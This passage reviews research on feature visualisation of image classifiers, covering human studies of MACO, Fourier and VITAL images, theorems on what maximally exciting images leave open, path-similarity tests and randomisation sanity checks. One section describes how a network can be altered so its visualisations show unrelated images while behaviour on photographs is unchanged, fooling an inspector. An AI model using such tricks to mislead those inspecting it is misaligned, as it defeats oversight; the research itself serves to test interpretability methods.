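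Recognition alone could produce differences as large as the ones they found. Suppose people are right 90% of the time when they recognise the category and 60% of the time when they don't. If they recognised it in 20% of the Fourier images, 50% of the masked MACO images and 63% of the unmasked ones, the groups would score 66%, 75% and 79%, as in the illustration above. People would then have learned from MACO which category the unit stands for, but nothing about how the network detects it.

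Researchers already know a logit's category from its label. The word "peacock" or a photograph of one might have helped participants as much as the best visualisation did, but no group saw either. Zimmermann and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using hidden channels. They also checked that their reference photographs seldom shared a category with the photograph in the question.

The study is still good evidence that MACO makes the network's own information about a category easier for people to see, because the magnitude constraint can't produce a recognisable peacock by itself. CLIP's higher recognition rates for MACO are consistent with this. Fel and colleagues go further than this when they describe the result as causal understanding of the network's activations.

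### How much of the gain comes from the prior

None of these experiments included visualisations made without any spectral prior. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues tested only the Fourier method, and Fel and colleagues compared it with a stricter prior. The studies therefore don't show whether people would predict a unit's response better or worse from the raw result of the search, though most people would probably learn little from its speckle.

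The comparison between MACO and Fourier also doesn't isolate the effect of the magnitude constraint. The two methods used different augmentations in Fel and colleagues' benchmark, and they describe no separate settings for the human study. Most of MACO's improvement in FID depended on its crops, so the crops may also explain some of the MACO groups' advantage.

Görgün and colleagues, who gave MACO and Fourier the same augmentations, also ran an occlusion study with 42 people. It tested four category logits and nine hidden neurons in ResNet50. The category part also included DeepInversion, an earlier method that reconstructs images of a category using a network's activation statistics.

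| Method | Correct, categories | Mean confidence (of 3) | Correct, hidden neurons | Mean confidence (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 2.45 | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | not available | not available |
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95.2% | 2.43 |

These percentages are based on few answers. They are consistent with each method having received 42 answers about categories and 126 about hidden neurons. MACO's lead over Fourier would then be one answer for categories and two for hidden neurons. Even if we treat all the answers about hidden neurons as independent, the true difference for those neurons could be anywhere from about 10 points in MACO's favour to about 6 points in Fourier's. This result neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage that Fel and colleagues found.

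VITAL's lead over MACO on hidden neurons would be eight answers out of 126, which also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Görgün and colleagues report no significance tests for this study and no control group without visualisations. A control group matters here because everyone scored so high. In Fel and colleagues' pilot, people reached 83% without help, so 87% might reflect easy questions as much as informative pictures.

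The Fourier images in this study may also have been poor examples of the method. Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images excited channels in GoogLeNet about ten times as strongly as photographs did, whereas Görgün and colleagues' Fourier images usually excited a hidden neuron in ResNet50 less than its top photographs did. Differences between the networks and units could explain part of this gap, but so could less suitable settings for the Fourier images.

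### Ratings of how well a picture fits

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate visualisations without predicting anything. They first rated, from 1 to 5, how well each category visualisation matched its category's name. They then rated how well visualisations of hidden neurons matched the patches of photographs that activated those neurons most. VITAL received far more scores of 4 and 5 than the other methods in both parts.

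A rating of this kind measures how good the match looks, which is closer to naturalness or persuasiveness. It can't show that a picture is accurate, because it has no right answer. For hidden neurons, the design of the comparison also favours VITAL, because participants rated how closely each image resembled the kind of patches that VITAL imitates.

In the last part, participants described category visualisations in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the category's name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. Since the participants did not see the names, this is a fair test of whether people can recognise the category. As with Fel and colleagues' logits, people can recognise the category without knowing what the network uses to detect it.

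### Confidence and accuracy

Fel and colleagues asked participants only for a choice, so their study can't show whether people were overconfident. The other occlusion study on hidden channels, the photograph task and the VITAL study all recorded confidence, but none was designed to test the critics' claim that spectral priors make visualisations persuasive rather than accurate.

In the laboratory, confidence and accuracy moved together. When participants were right, they were much more often highly confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and they answered almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitively the synthetic images explained photographs that excited the same channel. The average rating was close to neutral on a scale from −100 to 100, and ratings varied widely, even though the researchers had picked these channels for being interpretable.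 A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of. Participants in this study, at least, don't seem to have found the synthetic images especially convincing.

Zimmermann and colleagues note that when the same task was run online, participants seemed more confident with synthetic images than the laboratory participants had been, although the online participants were right only 65% of the time. Their confidence could have been misplaced. But the two groups were different people in different settings, and the online participants may have used the confidence scale differently.

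In Görgün and colleagues' study, the methods with higher accuracy also had higher confidence, with one exception. People were more confident with VITAL's category images than with DeepInversion's, but their answers were 100% correct with both, so the extra confidence can't count as overconfidence. The comparison relevant to the magnitude constraint is between Fourier and MACO. Confidence on hidden neurons was 0.09 higher with MACO and accuracy was 1.6 points higher, but both differences are too small to interpret.

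Confidence was rated on a three-point scale ("not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident"), so we can't tell whether an average of 2.4 is too high for someone who is right 90% of the time. We can still check whether one set of images leaves people more confident than another that leads to the same accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion study nearly meets this condition, because synthetic images and photographs gave almost the same accuracy. They plotted the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers separately and released their data, but they did not compare confidence between the two types of image in their written analysis. That comparison would show whether people are more confident with synthetic images than with photographs, but not whether the spectral prior is the reason, because every synthetic image in the study had the same prior.

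## Networks whose visualisations do not match their behaviour on photographs

A visualisation can explain a unit's response to photographs only if the unit processes visualisations and photographs similarly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks with units that process them differently, and proved that one can infer little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from the image that excites it most. They then measured how differently an ordinary network processes visualisations and photographs. They made their visualisations with Lucent, whose default settings include a spectral prior.

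### Units with two behaviours

Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to the network can replace it with a unit that still responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. Write $p$ for the response to feathers and $s$ for the response to doughnuts. The new unit computes

$$N(x)=\begin{cases}p(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a photograph}\\ s(x) & \text{if } x \text{ comes from the search}\end{cases}$$

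Gradient ascent starts from noise, which is not a photograph, so the search climbs $s$ from the first step. If no image along the way could pass for a photograph, the search never encounters $p$. The researchers proved that a neural network can compute such an $N$ whenever photographs and the images from the search don't overlap.

The network needs a way to tell visualisations from photographs, and this turned out to be easy. A small classifier got 99.49% right on images it hadn't seen, including visualisations that were still being optimised. Geirhos and colleagues used it to alter every logit of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They could give each category the visualisation of a different category, or make a unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*.

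Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers' second construction uses this difference by adding a component that is inactive on photographs but dominates the response at higher activations. With this component, all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualisations, even when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

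The table shows that neither change affected the network much on photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet categories, and NINCO contains only photographs of objects outside those categories.

| | Detecting synthetic images (Inception-V1) | Responding to high activation (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | from 69.146% to 68.744% | unchanged |
| Same prediction as before, ImageNet-V2 | 99.52% | 100% |
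| Same prediction as before, NINCO | 98.62% | 100% |

In words, Geirhos and colleagues define a visualisation method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes the converse, in which two units have the same visualisation but behave differently. The altered feather unit is an example of both, because it behaves like the original feather unit but has the same visualisation as the doughnut unit.

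These results show that such units can be built, but they don't suggest that ordinary training produces them. The researchers doubt that this kind of deception is often plausible, though it would matter to a regulator who relied on visualisations to inspect a company's network. They also point out that anyone who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it, and that in the first construction the components feeding the altered unit keep their original visualisations. Other researchers have since manipulated visualisations by fine-tuning a network.

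Adversarial training, which makes visualisations more readable, did not prevent either manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues' classifier, trained on Inception-V1's visualisations, also recognised those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 99.19% accuracy. The second construction was slightly harder in that network because some photographs excited a unit more than its visualisation did. The researchers had to let the added component also respond to a few photographs, which lowered accuracy from 63.924% to 63.784%.

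### What the extremes of a function leave open

The theorems concern what a viewer could learn from a perfect search. Treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues define its visualisation as

$$\Phi(f)=\big(x_{\min},\;x_{\max},\;f_{\min},\;f_{\max}\big)$$

These are the images with the lowest and highest activation, and their activation values. They give the viewer more information than most real visualisations, which come from a local peak and often show only the high-activation image.

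A viewer has to turn those four items into a prediction for every other image. Call any rule for doing so a decoder, $D$. One decoder ignores the images and always predicts the activation halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so its error can never exceed half the range. Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every function $f$ in the family under study, the family contains a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

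$$\max_x\,\big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem holds for the family of all functions, the functions neural networks can compute, and monotonic functions, which only rise or only fall.

The proof needs only two functions with the same extremes. For an image that consists of a single number $x$, take

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

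Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a minimum activation of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum activation of 1 at $x=1$. At $x=\tfrac12$, $f_1$ is 0 but $f_2$ is 1. A decoder receives the same information about both functions, so it must make the same prediction for $x=\tfrac12$, and that prediction is wrong by at least one half for one of them.

These functions have flat stretches, so $f_1$ is at its lowest everywhere from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and the example depends on choosing 0 from among the ties. The same problem occurs without ties. The functions $x^{20}$ and $1-(1-x)^{20}$ each have a single lowest point at 0 and a single highest point at 1, but at $x=\tfrac12$ they are within a millionth of 0 and 1 respectively.

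A second theorem shows that even predicting whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum cannot be guaranteed. It covers the same families, and also convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. Knowing that a function is convex might reduce the worst error from half the range to a quarter, but no further.

The inputs that most and least excite a unit can also fail to determine its other responses when the unit is linear and takes two or more pixels. Suppose one unit responds only to the brightness of the first pixel and another only to the darkness of the second. If every pixel must lie between black and white, a picture with a white first pixel and a black second pixel excites both units fully, and the reverse picture gives both their lowest activation. An all-white picture separates them, exciting the first unit fully and the second not at all. The extremes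 always determine everything else only for constant functions and for linear functions of a single number.

Showing several strongly exciting images, or using photographs instead of synthetic images, doesn't solve the problem, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ near each one.

### The worst-case objection

The theorems establish that a misleading function exists, but not that training would ever produce it. A defender of feature visualisation could accept them and reply that visualisations of real units are less misleading.

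Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple and belong to large families of similar functions, so they are not strange cases that training would be unlikely to reach. In the example above, for instance, one thresholded neuron is enough to compute $f_1$, and $f_2$ is one minus another such neuron. But they accept that some counterexamples may be more likely than others, depending on the training data. Estimating how likely would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which they leave as an open problem.

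Borowski and colleagues found that people predict units' responses better than chance in most of the layers they tested. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. A viewer's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit a particular unit, but for every unit it suits, the family contains another with the same extremes that would mislead the viewer. They add that a viewer who does much better than chance on one function must do much worse than chance on another, and cannot know beforehand which of the two a given unit resembles.

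In some of the families the theorems cover, a viewer can still be right most of the time. Suppose a viewer predicts a high activation for any $x$ above $\tfrac12$ and a low one for any $x$ below it. If the inputs are spread evenly, the viewer is right 75% of the time for both $f_1$ and $f_2$. For any monotonic function that rises from $x=0$ to $x=1$, the same rule is right at least half the time. Theorem 1 still holds, because it concerns the single input with the largest error, whereas experiments with people measure average success over many images. If a unit can be any function at all, the rule can be wrong almost everywhere. How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how simple trained units are, which the theorems don't establish.

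Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that people understand units better when the units behave more like straight lines, as would be expected if simple functions are easier to understand from their extremes. They used 84 units of Inception-V1 that already had scores for how well people understood them. For each unit, they started a search from photographs that excited it and measured how sharply the direction of steepest ascent turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start were easier for people to understand (a rank correlation of −0.36). Turns later in the search added little, and another measure of straightness, the distance from a direct line between the first and last images, showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

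### Comparing the paths of images through a network

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a test based on path similarity for networks that nobody has manipulated. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as those photographs do.

For two images and one layer, they listed all the layer's activations for each image and calculated the rank correlation $\rho$, which is high if the strongest activations for one image are also the strongest for the other. They compared three kinds of pair:

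1. two photographs from the same category, such as two cats
2. two photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane
3. a visualisation of a category's logit and a photograph from that category.

The first two are baselines. The researchers rescaled the similarity of visualisations so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different ones:

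$$\text{path similarity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{visualisation}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

They used logits because a "cat" logit should respond to cats, whereas nobody can say in advance which photographs should resemble the visualisation of a hidden unit.

A full comparison of the photographs at Inception-V1's 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten randomly chosen categories, ten visualisations of each, and a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

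Path similarity was roughly zero through about the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a visualisation of a category resembled photographs of that category little more than photographs of other categories did. Similarity increased only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have different edges and colours from a photograph, so a low score in the earliest layers isn't very worrying. They are more concerned about the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues described as responding to parts of objects. The higher scores in the last layers are weaker evidence than they seem. The search raises the category's logit, so these layers have to respond somewhat as they do to photographs of that category, whatever happens in the earlier layers.

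Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. For these ten logits, there is strong evidence that the network processes visualisations and natural images differently, but the measured difference may be too large. One layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle. A visualisation that repeats an animal's eye in several corners may therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Position matters less in later layers, where the grid is coarser, which could also explain part of the rise in correlation towards the end of the network. This is an inference, because Geirhos and colleagues did not separate the effect of position from that of content.

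### Shifted datasets and cows on grass

Visualisations might score low because they are unlike the photographs the network was trained on, in which case any unfamiliar image would score as badly. After a reviewer raised this possibility, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both baselines with ImageNet-V2, on which standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate, and with NINCO, which contains objects the network was never trained to classify.

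Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same NINCO category followed much more similar paths through the network than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its category did. If unfamiliarity were enough to explain the difference, the paths of the two NINCO photographs would also have been quite different. The researchers conclude that an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, unless visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

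That second possibility is hard to dismiss because NINCO, despite its new objects, still consists of photographs, which have edges, shading and roughly one-over-frequency spectra. The control therefore rules out unfamiliar subjects as the explanation but leaves open whether the cause is the image's frequency content, the arrangement of its parts or something else about how the search made it.

A misleading visualisation can also pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds to the grass but not to the cow. If a visualisation of this unit shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process it much as it processes the photographs, so the visualisation will score well even though a viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The photographs that excite the unit most would also pass, simply because they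 are photographs. So while a low score is a reason to distrust a visualisation, a high score does not show that it is faithful.

### Whether a natural spectrum closes the gap

The first construction depends on a reliable difference between photographs and synthetic images. Fel and colleagues write that holding the magnitudes constant keeps MACO's visualisations in the space of natural images. If that were literally true, the two kinds of image would overlap, and the construction might not work.

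The Fourier preconditioner doesn't make visualisations indistinguishable from photographs, since Geirhos and colleagues' classifier recognised images made with it almost perfectly. When they turned off the random shifts, scalings and rotations, the images changed considerably, but the classifier recognised them just as well without further training.

Geirhos and colleagues did not test MACO, so the rest of this comparison is inference. A magnitude constraint would remove one obvious clue that an image is a visualisation, its excess of fine detail. But MACO starts from random phases, and its finished images still differ from photographs in how their waves line up. Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes partly by experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. A classifier inside a network may not share people's lower sensitivity to magnitude.

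The fixed magnitudes may even make detection easier, because no real photograph has an exactly average spectrum. Suppose the real and imaginary parts of a photograph's Fourier components vary like independent draws from the same bell curve. The magnitude at any one frequency then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{\pi}-1}\approx 52\%$$

of its average. A graph of one photograph's magnitudes is therefore ragged, while MACO's follow the average exactly at every frequency. A program that measured this raggedness could easily identify a complete MACO image, provided that the transparency mask and limits on pixel values had not disturbed the magnitudes too much.

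During the search, MACO gives the network enlarged crops with added noise instead of the complete image, so its inputs no longer have the exact average spectrum. But enlarging leaves almost nothing at the finest frequencies except the noise, which is equally strong at every frequency. This also distinguishes the crops from photographs, which rarely have such a spectrum. MACO can therefore match the average spectrum of photographs across the whole image while giving the network inputs that don't match it.

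A spectral prior might do more to disrupt the second construction, which depends on visualisations exciting a unit more than photographs do. In Görgün and colleagues' tests on hidden neurons of ResNet50, MACO images exceeded the activation of a top photograph in only about a quarter of comparisons. If a magnitude constraint keeps the activation within the range of photographs, the hidden component stays inactive and the search maximises the unit's normal response. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that a method that raised the activation only to a chosen limit might escape this manipulation, but they expect that a determined person would then adapt the manipulation. One way would be to let the hidden component respond to a few photographs, which reduced accuracy very little in the adversarially trained network.

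However, Görgün and colleagues' low activations may partly reflect their settings. They also got low activations with the Fourier method, which Geirhos and colleagues used to produce visualisations with far higher activations than photographs in a ResNet-50.

### The theorems under a magnitude constraint

Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation might allow reliable predictions for linear units, and limiting the image's total energy does allow them. The image that most activates a unit is then a copy of the unit's weights. Together with the unit's highest and lowest activations, this image determines its response to every other image. The two units that shared a picture under pixel limits would have different pictures under an energy limit, because each picture would change only the pixel its unit responds to.

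A magnitude constraint does not have this benefit, because the best image no longer contains the magnitudes of the weights, as with the narrow and wide spot detectors. $f_{\max}$ adds only one number about all the missing magnitudes. So whether regularisation makes the extremes more informative depends on the kind used, and for linear units a spectral constraint makes them less informative than a plain energy limit does.

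For units in general, the constraint adds a further difficulty. Let $S$ be the set of images with MACO's magnitudes $r$. For any function $f$, define

$$f'(x)=f(x)+c\sum_{u,v}\big(M(u,v)-r(u,v)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the magnitude of $x$ and $c$ is any constant. On every image in $S$ the added sum is zero, so $f$ and $f'$ agree completely, and MACO's search would go the same way for both if it showed the unit whole images instead of crops. A photograph almost never has exactly the magnitudes $r$, so the two functions can differ on practically every photograph. Under Theorem 1, a viewer who knew a unit's response to every image would have nothing left to predict. Here, even a viewer who knew the response to every image in $S$ would learn nothing certain about photographs.

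This argument has the same weakness as other worst-case arguments, and defenders can reply that a unit trained on photographs is unlikely to treat average magnitudes in such a special way. If the unit is linear, agreement on all of $S$ forces agreement everywhere. A unit whose activation changes slowly as the image changes would also have to respond similarly to a photograph and to the nearest image in $S$. That nearest image has the photograph's own phases, but on the same bell-curve assumption, the difference between the two has about 46% of the photograph's contrast. Ordinary networks can change their answer after far smaller changes, so smoothness alone does little to guarantee similar responses.

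A preconditioner excludes no images, so if the search finds the true maximum, it leaves $\Phi(f)$ and the theorems exactly as they were.

### Path similarity with other methods

The visualisations with low path-similarity scores were made with a spectral prior, so pushing an image towards a natural spectrum was not enough to make Inception-V1 process it like a photograph. We can't tell from these scores whether the prior helped, because Geirhos and colleagues did not include visualisations made without one.

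*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test on the same network with a method that starts from a photograph $x_0$. It uses the Fourier parametrisation and maximises

$$a(x)-\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert$$

where $h$ gives the activations of one layer. The second term penalises an image if the network's response to it in that layer moves far from its response to the original photograph. For the path test, the researchers used a fairly early layer and altered 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 categories. They repeated this with five values of $\lambda$, from 0 to 10, and left out comparisons between an altered image and its own starting photograph.

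Ordinary feature visualisations again scored poorly. With a moderate penalty, the altered photographs correlated more strongly with other photographs of their category than those photographs did with one another. With no penalty, the images' scores moved away from those of photographs and towards those of ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers.

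These runs used the same parametrisation and starting photographs and differed only in the strength of the penalty. A spectral prior and a photographic starting point were therefore not enough to keep the images on a natural path without the penalty on activations. Part of the penalty's success follows from the design, because the method ties an early layer's activations to those of a real photograph and the test compares activations with those of real photographs. The results for later layers are more informative, because the penalty did not act on them directly.

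The altered photographs also scored higher on path similarity than pairs of photographs from the same category, which Geirhos and colleagues had assumed set the upper limit. This is probably because strengthening what is typical of a category makes an image more like the average member than most real members are. A very high score may therefore reflect how typical an image is rather than how accurately it shows what the unit uses. When people were tested on choosing between two images, they were right 58.4% of the time with the altered photographs and 55.9% with the photographs that excited the unit most.

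Starting a visualisation from a photograph can also mislead. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" logit, school bus features appeared in it, although the original image had strongly suppressed that logit. They warn that a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original, and recommend masking regions that had little influence on the unit.

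None of these studies reports a comparable path-similarity result for MACO. *Feature Accentuation* compared it with the Fourier method only by eye, fixing the magnitudes at those of the starting photograph instead of the ImageNet average. Taking the magnitudes from a real picture would remove the unnaturally smooth spectrum. The MACO images were slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier ones, and the researchers suspected that the constraint was too strict for this purpose.

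The closest evidence on ordinary MACO images comes from Görgün and colleagues, who made a two-dimensional map of ResNet50's pre-logit activations for five dog breeds. Photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed, while the visualisations from the Fourier-based methods all fell at one point away from those clusters. Such maps distort distances, so this one shows that the visualisations were unusual but not by how much.

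They also reported the two categories that ResNet50 considered most likely for images of a tiger and a Maltese dog.

| Image | Tiger | Maltese dog |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | tiger 86%, tiger cat 14% | Maltese dog 98%, Lhasa 1% |
| MACO | tiger 58%, apiary 16% | silky terrier 41%, coral reef 20% |

The network's second choice was a similar animal for the photographs, but an apiary for one MACO image and a coral reef for the other. This suggests that the MACO images contained patterns the network associates with quite different things. The researchers selected these two examples, which concern the network's output and not the layers leading to it. But the MACO images had natural magnitudes, and the network still did not respond to them as it does to photographs of the same animals.

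## Checks that separate the prior's contribution from the unit's

At least four things shape a feature visualisation: the prior, the network's architecture, its trained weights and the choice of unit. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Several checks do this, but each can give a reassuring result for the wrong reason.

### Random phases with the same spectrum

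The easiest control keeps the visualisation's amplitude spectrum but removes the unit's contribution. A researcher adds a random shift to every phase in the finished visualisation and turns the result back into a picture. In a colour image, red, green and blue need the same shift at each frequency, or the control will also lose the natural correlation between colours. If the method uses a transparency mask, as MACO does, the control needs the same mask, because the mask's outline alone can suggest an object.

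If viewers rate the scrambled pictures just as natural as the originals, their ratings reflect the spectrum. If they see fur or water in the scrambled pictures, some of the fur and water in the originals may also come from the prior.

Checking that a visualisation excites the unit more than its scrambled versions do is a very weak test. For a linear unit that detects brightness at a single pixel, in a 224-by-224-pixel picture with one-over-frequency magnitudes, the best arrangement of phases produces an activation about 137 standard deviations above the average for random arrangements. A search that achieved only a twentieth of that increase would still beat practically every random picture. A search on almost any network also aligns the phases of some frequencies, so a visualisation can look much more structured than its scrambled version without showing anything specific to the unit.

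Scrambling one octave at a time is more informative. The spectrum stays natural, and the drop in activation measures how much the unit's response to this image depends on how the waves in that band are arranged.

The benchmark by Fel and colleagues did not include the random-phase pictures from which MACO starts.

### Images that give the last layer no information

A closer control lets the network arrange the phases but gives it no unit to aim for. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, made such images for a different purpose. They were studying attribution methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Researchers often score these methods by replacing the highlighted pixels with something supposedly empty, such as a uniform colour or noise. Picard and colleagues found that networks confidently assigned categories to most of these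 empty images. They therefore kept MACO's fixed magnitudes $r$ and searched for the phases that make the input to the last layer zero:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ gives the last layer's input activations. If the search reaches zero, every logit equals its bias, which doesn't depend on the image.

An image of this kind has the same spectrum as a MACO visualisation and comes from the same network, but it wasn't optimised for any category. If viewers confidently name an object in it, their confidence about an ordinary MACO image is weaker evidence that the image is accurate.

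Picard and colleagues report that the control images vary greatly between networks, so the images reflect what each network is insensitive to as well as the prior. The search also silences only the input to the last layer. Channels in the middle of the network may still respond strongly, so the control is better suited to logits than to hidden units.

### The same procedure on a network that has learned nothing

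In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by comparing a trained network's saliency maps, which are heat maps of the important pixels, with the maps they got after replacing its weights with random ones. They randomised the layers either cumulatively from the output layer down, which they call cascading randomisation, or one at a time. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes in these tests, it can't explain what the network has learned.

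When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map however much of the network they randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In this case, discarding negative gradients made the pictures cleaner and more attractive but also less dependent on the network. Critics suspect spectral priors of doing the same.

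Judging by eye was unreliable here too. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the rank correlation between the signed maps had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

To apply the test to feature visualisation, a researcher would use the same spectrum, augmentations, starting phases and number of steps on the trained and untrained networks. If people find the untrained network's pictures just as readable, the readability comes from the prior and the architecture. The architecture can contribute a good deal. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which networks with random initial weights, fitted to a single image, removed noise and filled in missing parts.

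Researchers who compare the pictures numerically have to allow for the shared spectrum. Correlations between 224-pixel pictures with one-over-frequency magnitudes and unrelated phases average zero, but their standard deviation is about 0.07, some 17 times the figure for white noise, because a few broad waves dominate each picture. Two runs on the same unit can also put the same pattern in different places. Researchers therefore need to compare how much pictures differ across units with how much they differ across repeated runs on one unit.

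A visualisation can pass the randomisation test only because the search failed on the untrained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, the picture would change even if the method showed little about the trained unit. Researchers can guard against this by checking that the search raised the random unit's activation well above its responses to photographs.

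Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a map that highlights the digit is reasonable for a trained network. An untrained network may produce the same map, but this similarity doesn't discredit the method. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed a photograph from one group of objects beside a photograph from another, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the test, but so did the plain gradient, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to tell good methods apart.

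The same caution applies to visualisations. A trained edge-detecting channel in the first layers may legitimately resemble an untrained one, so a similar picture doesn't necessarily mean the visualisation has failed.

*Feature Accentuation* applies a cascading randomisation test to a method that uses a spectral prior and alters a photograph to increase a unit's activation. The researchers used the Fourier parametrisation to alter one photograph of a junco towards each of four bird logits. With the trained network, the photograph changed towards the chosen bird. As they randomised more layers, it changed towards seemingly random targets, and eventually it stopped changing.

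The changes therefore depended on the trained weights, at least in this one photograph, which the researchers judged by eye. But at the last stage, when the network had lost everything it had learned, the method still produced a natural image, because it returned the original photograph. The researchers explain that the penalty on changes to an early layer's activations had come to dominate. The test therefore combines the effects of the starting photograph, the penalty and the spectral prior.

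An untrained network is also only one possible comparison, and others isolate different contributions.

| Comparison unit | What it shares with the target unit | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same unit in an untrained network | Prior and architecture | The effect of all training |
| The same logit after training on shuffled labels | Prior, architecture and training photographs | The effect of the true labels |
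| A random direction in the same layer | Prior, architecture and trained weights up to that layer | The effect of choosing this unit |

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher makes images of a target unit and a random unit, each with and without a spectral prior, and scores each image's naturalness from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Naturalness | With the prior | Without the prior |
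|---|---|---|
| Target unit | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Random unit | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The prior's average effect is the mean of the two differences along the rows, and the unit's is the mean of the two differences down the columns:

$$\frac{(0.70-0.20)+(0.60-0.15)}{2}=0.475,\qquad \frac{(0.70-0.60)+(0.20-0.15)}{2}=0.075$$

The target unit with the prior scores 0.55 higher than the random unit without it, and the prior accounts for 0.475 of that difference. If a researcher published only the top row, readers would not know that a random unit's images look almost as natural.

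Images can convey a lot about a unit even when the choice of unit has no effect on how natural they look. Visualisations for "white shark" and "pineapple" could be equally natural, and nobody would confuse them. The researcher therefore has to score identification separately. Suppose viewers see one of the target unit's images and choose which of ten units it came from, so that guessing gives 10%. Their accuracy could vary widely for the same naturalness scores.

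| Correct identification of the target unit | With the prior | Without the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 60% | 12% |
| Possibility B | 11% | 12% |

In A, the prior has made the unit's own information visible to people, as its defenders claim. In B, it has made the images more attractive without giving viewers any information, which is what its critics fear. If viewers in B were also more confident with the prior, the images would be persuasive without being accurate.

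### Matching images to units

The identification test requires several units and several images of each. On each trial, the viewer sees one visualisation and a few sets of photographs. Each set shows what strongly excites one unit, and the viewer chooses the set that belongs with the visualisation. The photographs should not be used to make or tune the visualisations.

The choice of alternatives largely determines the result. Recognising a dog is enough if one unit responds to dogs and the rest to buildings, but if all the units respond to dogs, viewers need to know whether the unit prefers a snout, a particular fur texture or a pair of ears. The narrow and wide spot detectors would be a good pair for testing a magnitude constraint, because their MACO images are identical, so viewers could only guess.

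A computer can run a version without viewers. For image $i$ and unit $j$, let

$$s_{ij}=\frac{a_j(x_i)-m_j}{d_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $j$'s activation on photographs. The image passes if its own unit has the highest score. Without the rescaling, a unit that responds strongly to everything would win too often. This version shows whether an image is specific to its unit, but speckle can pass it easily, since unreadable patterns may excite exactly the right unit. A method should therefore pass with human viewers as well.

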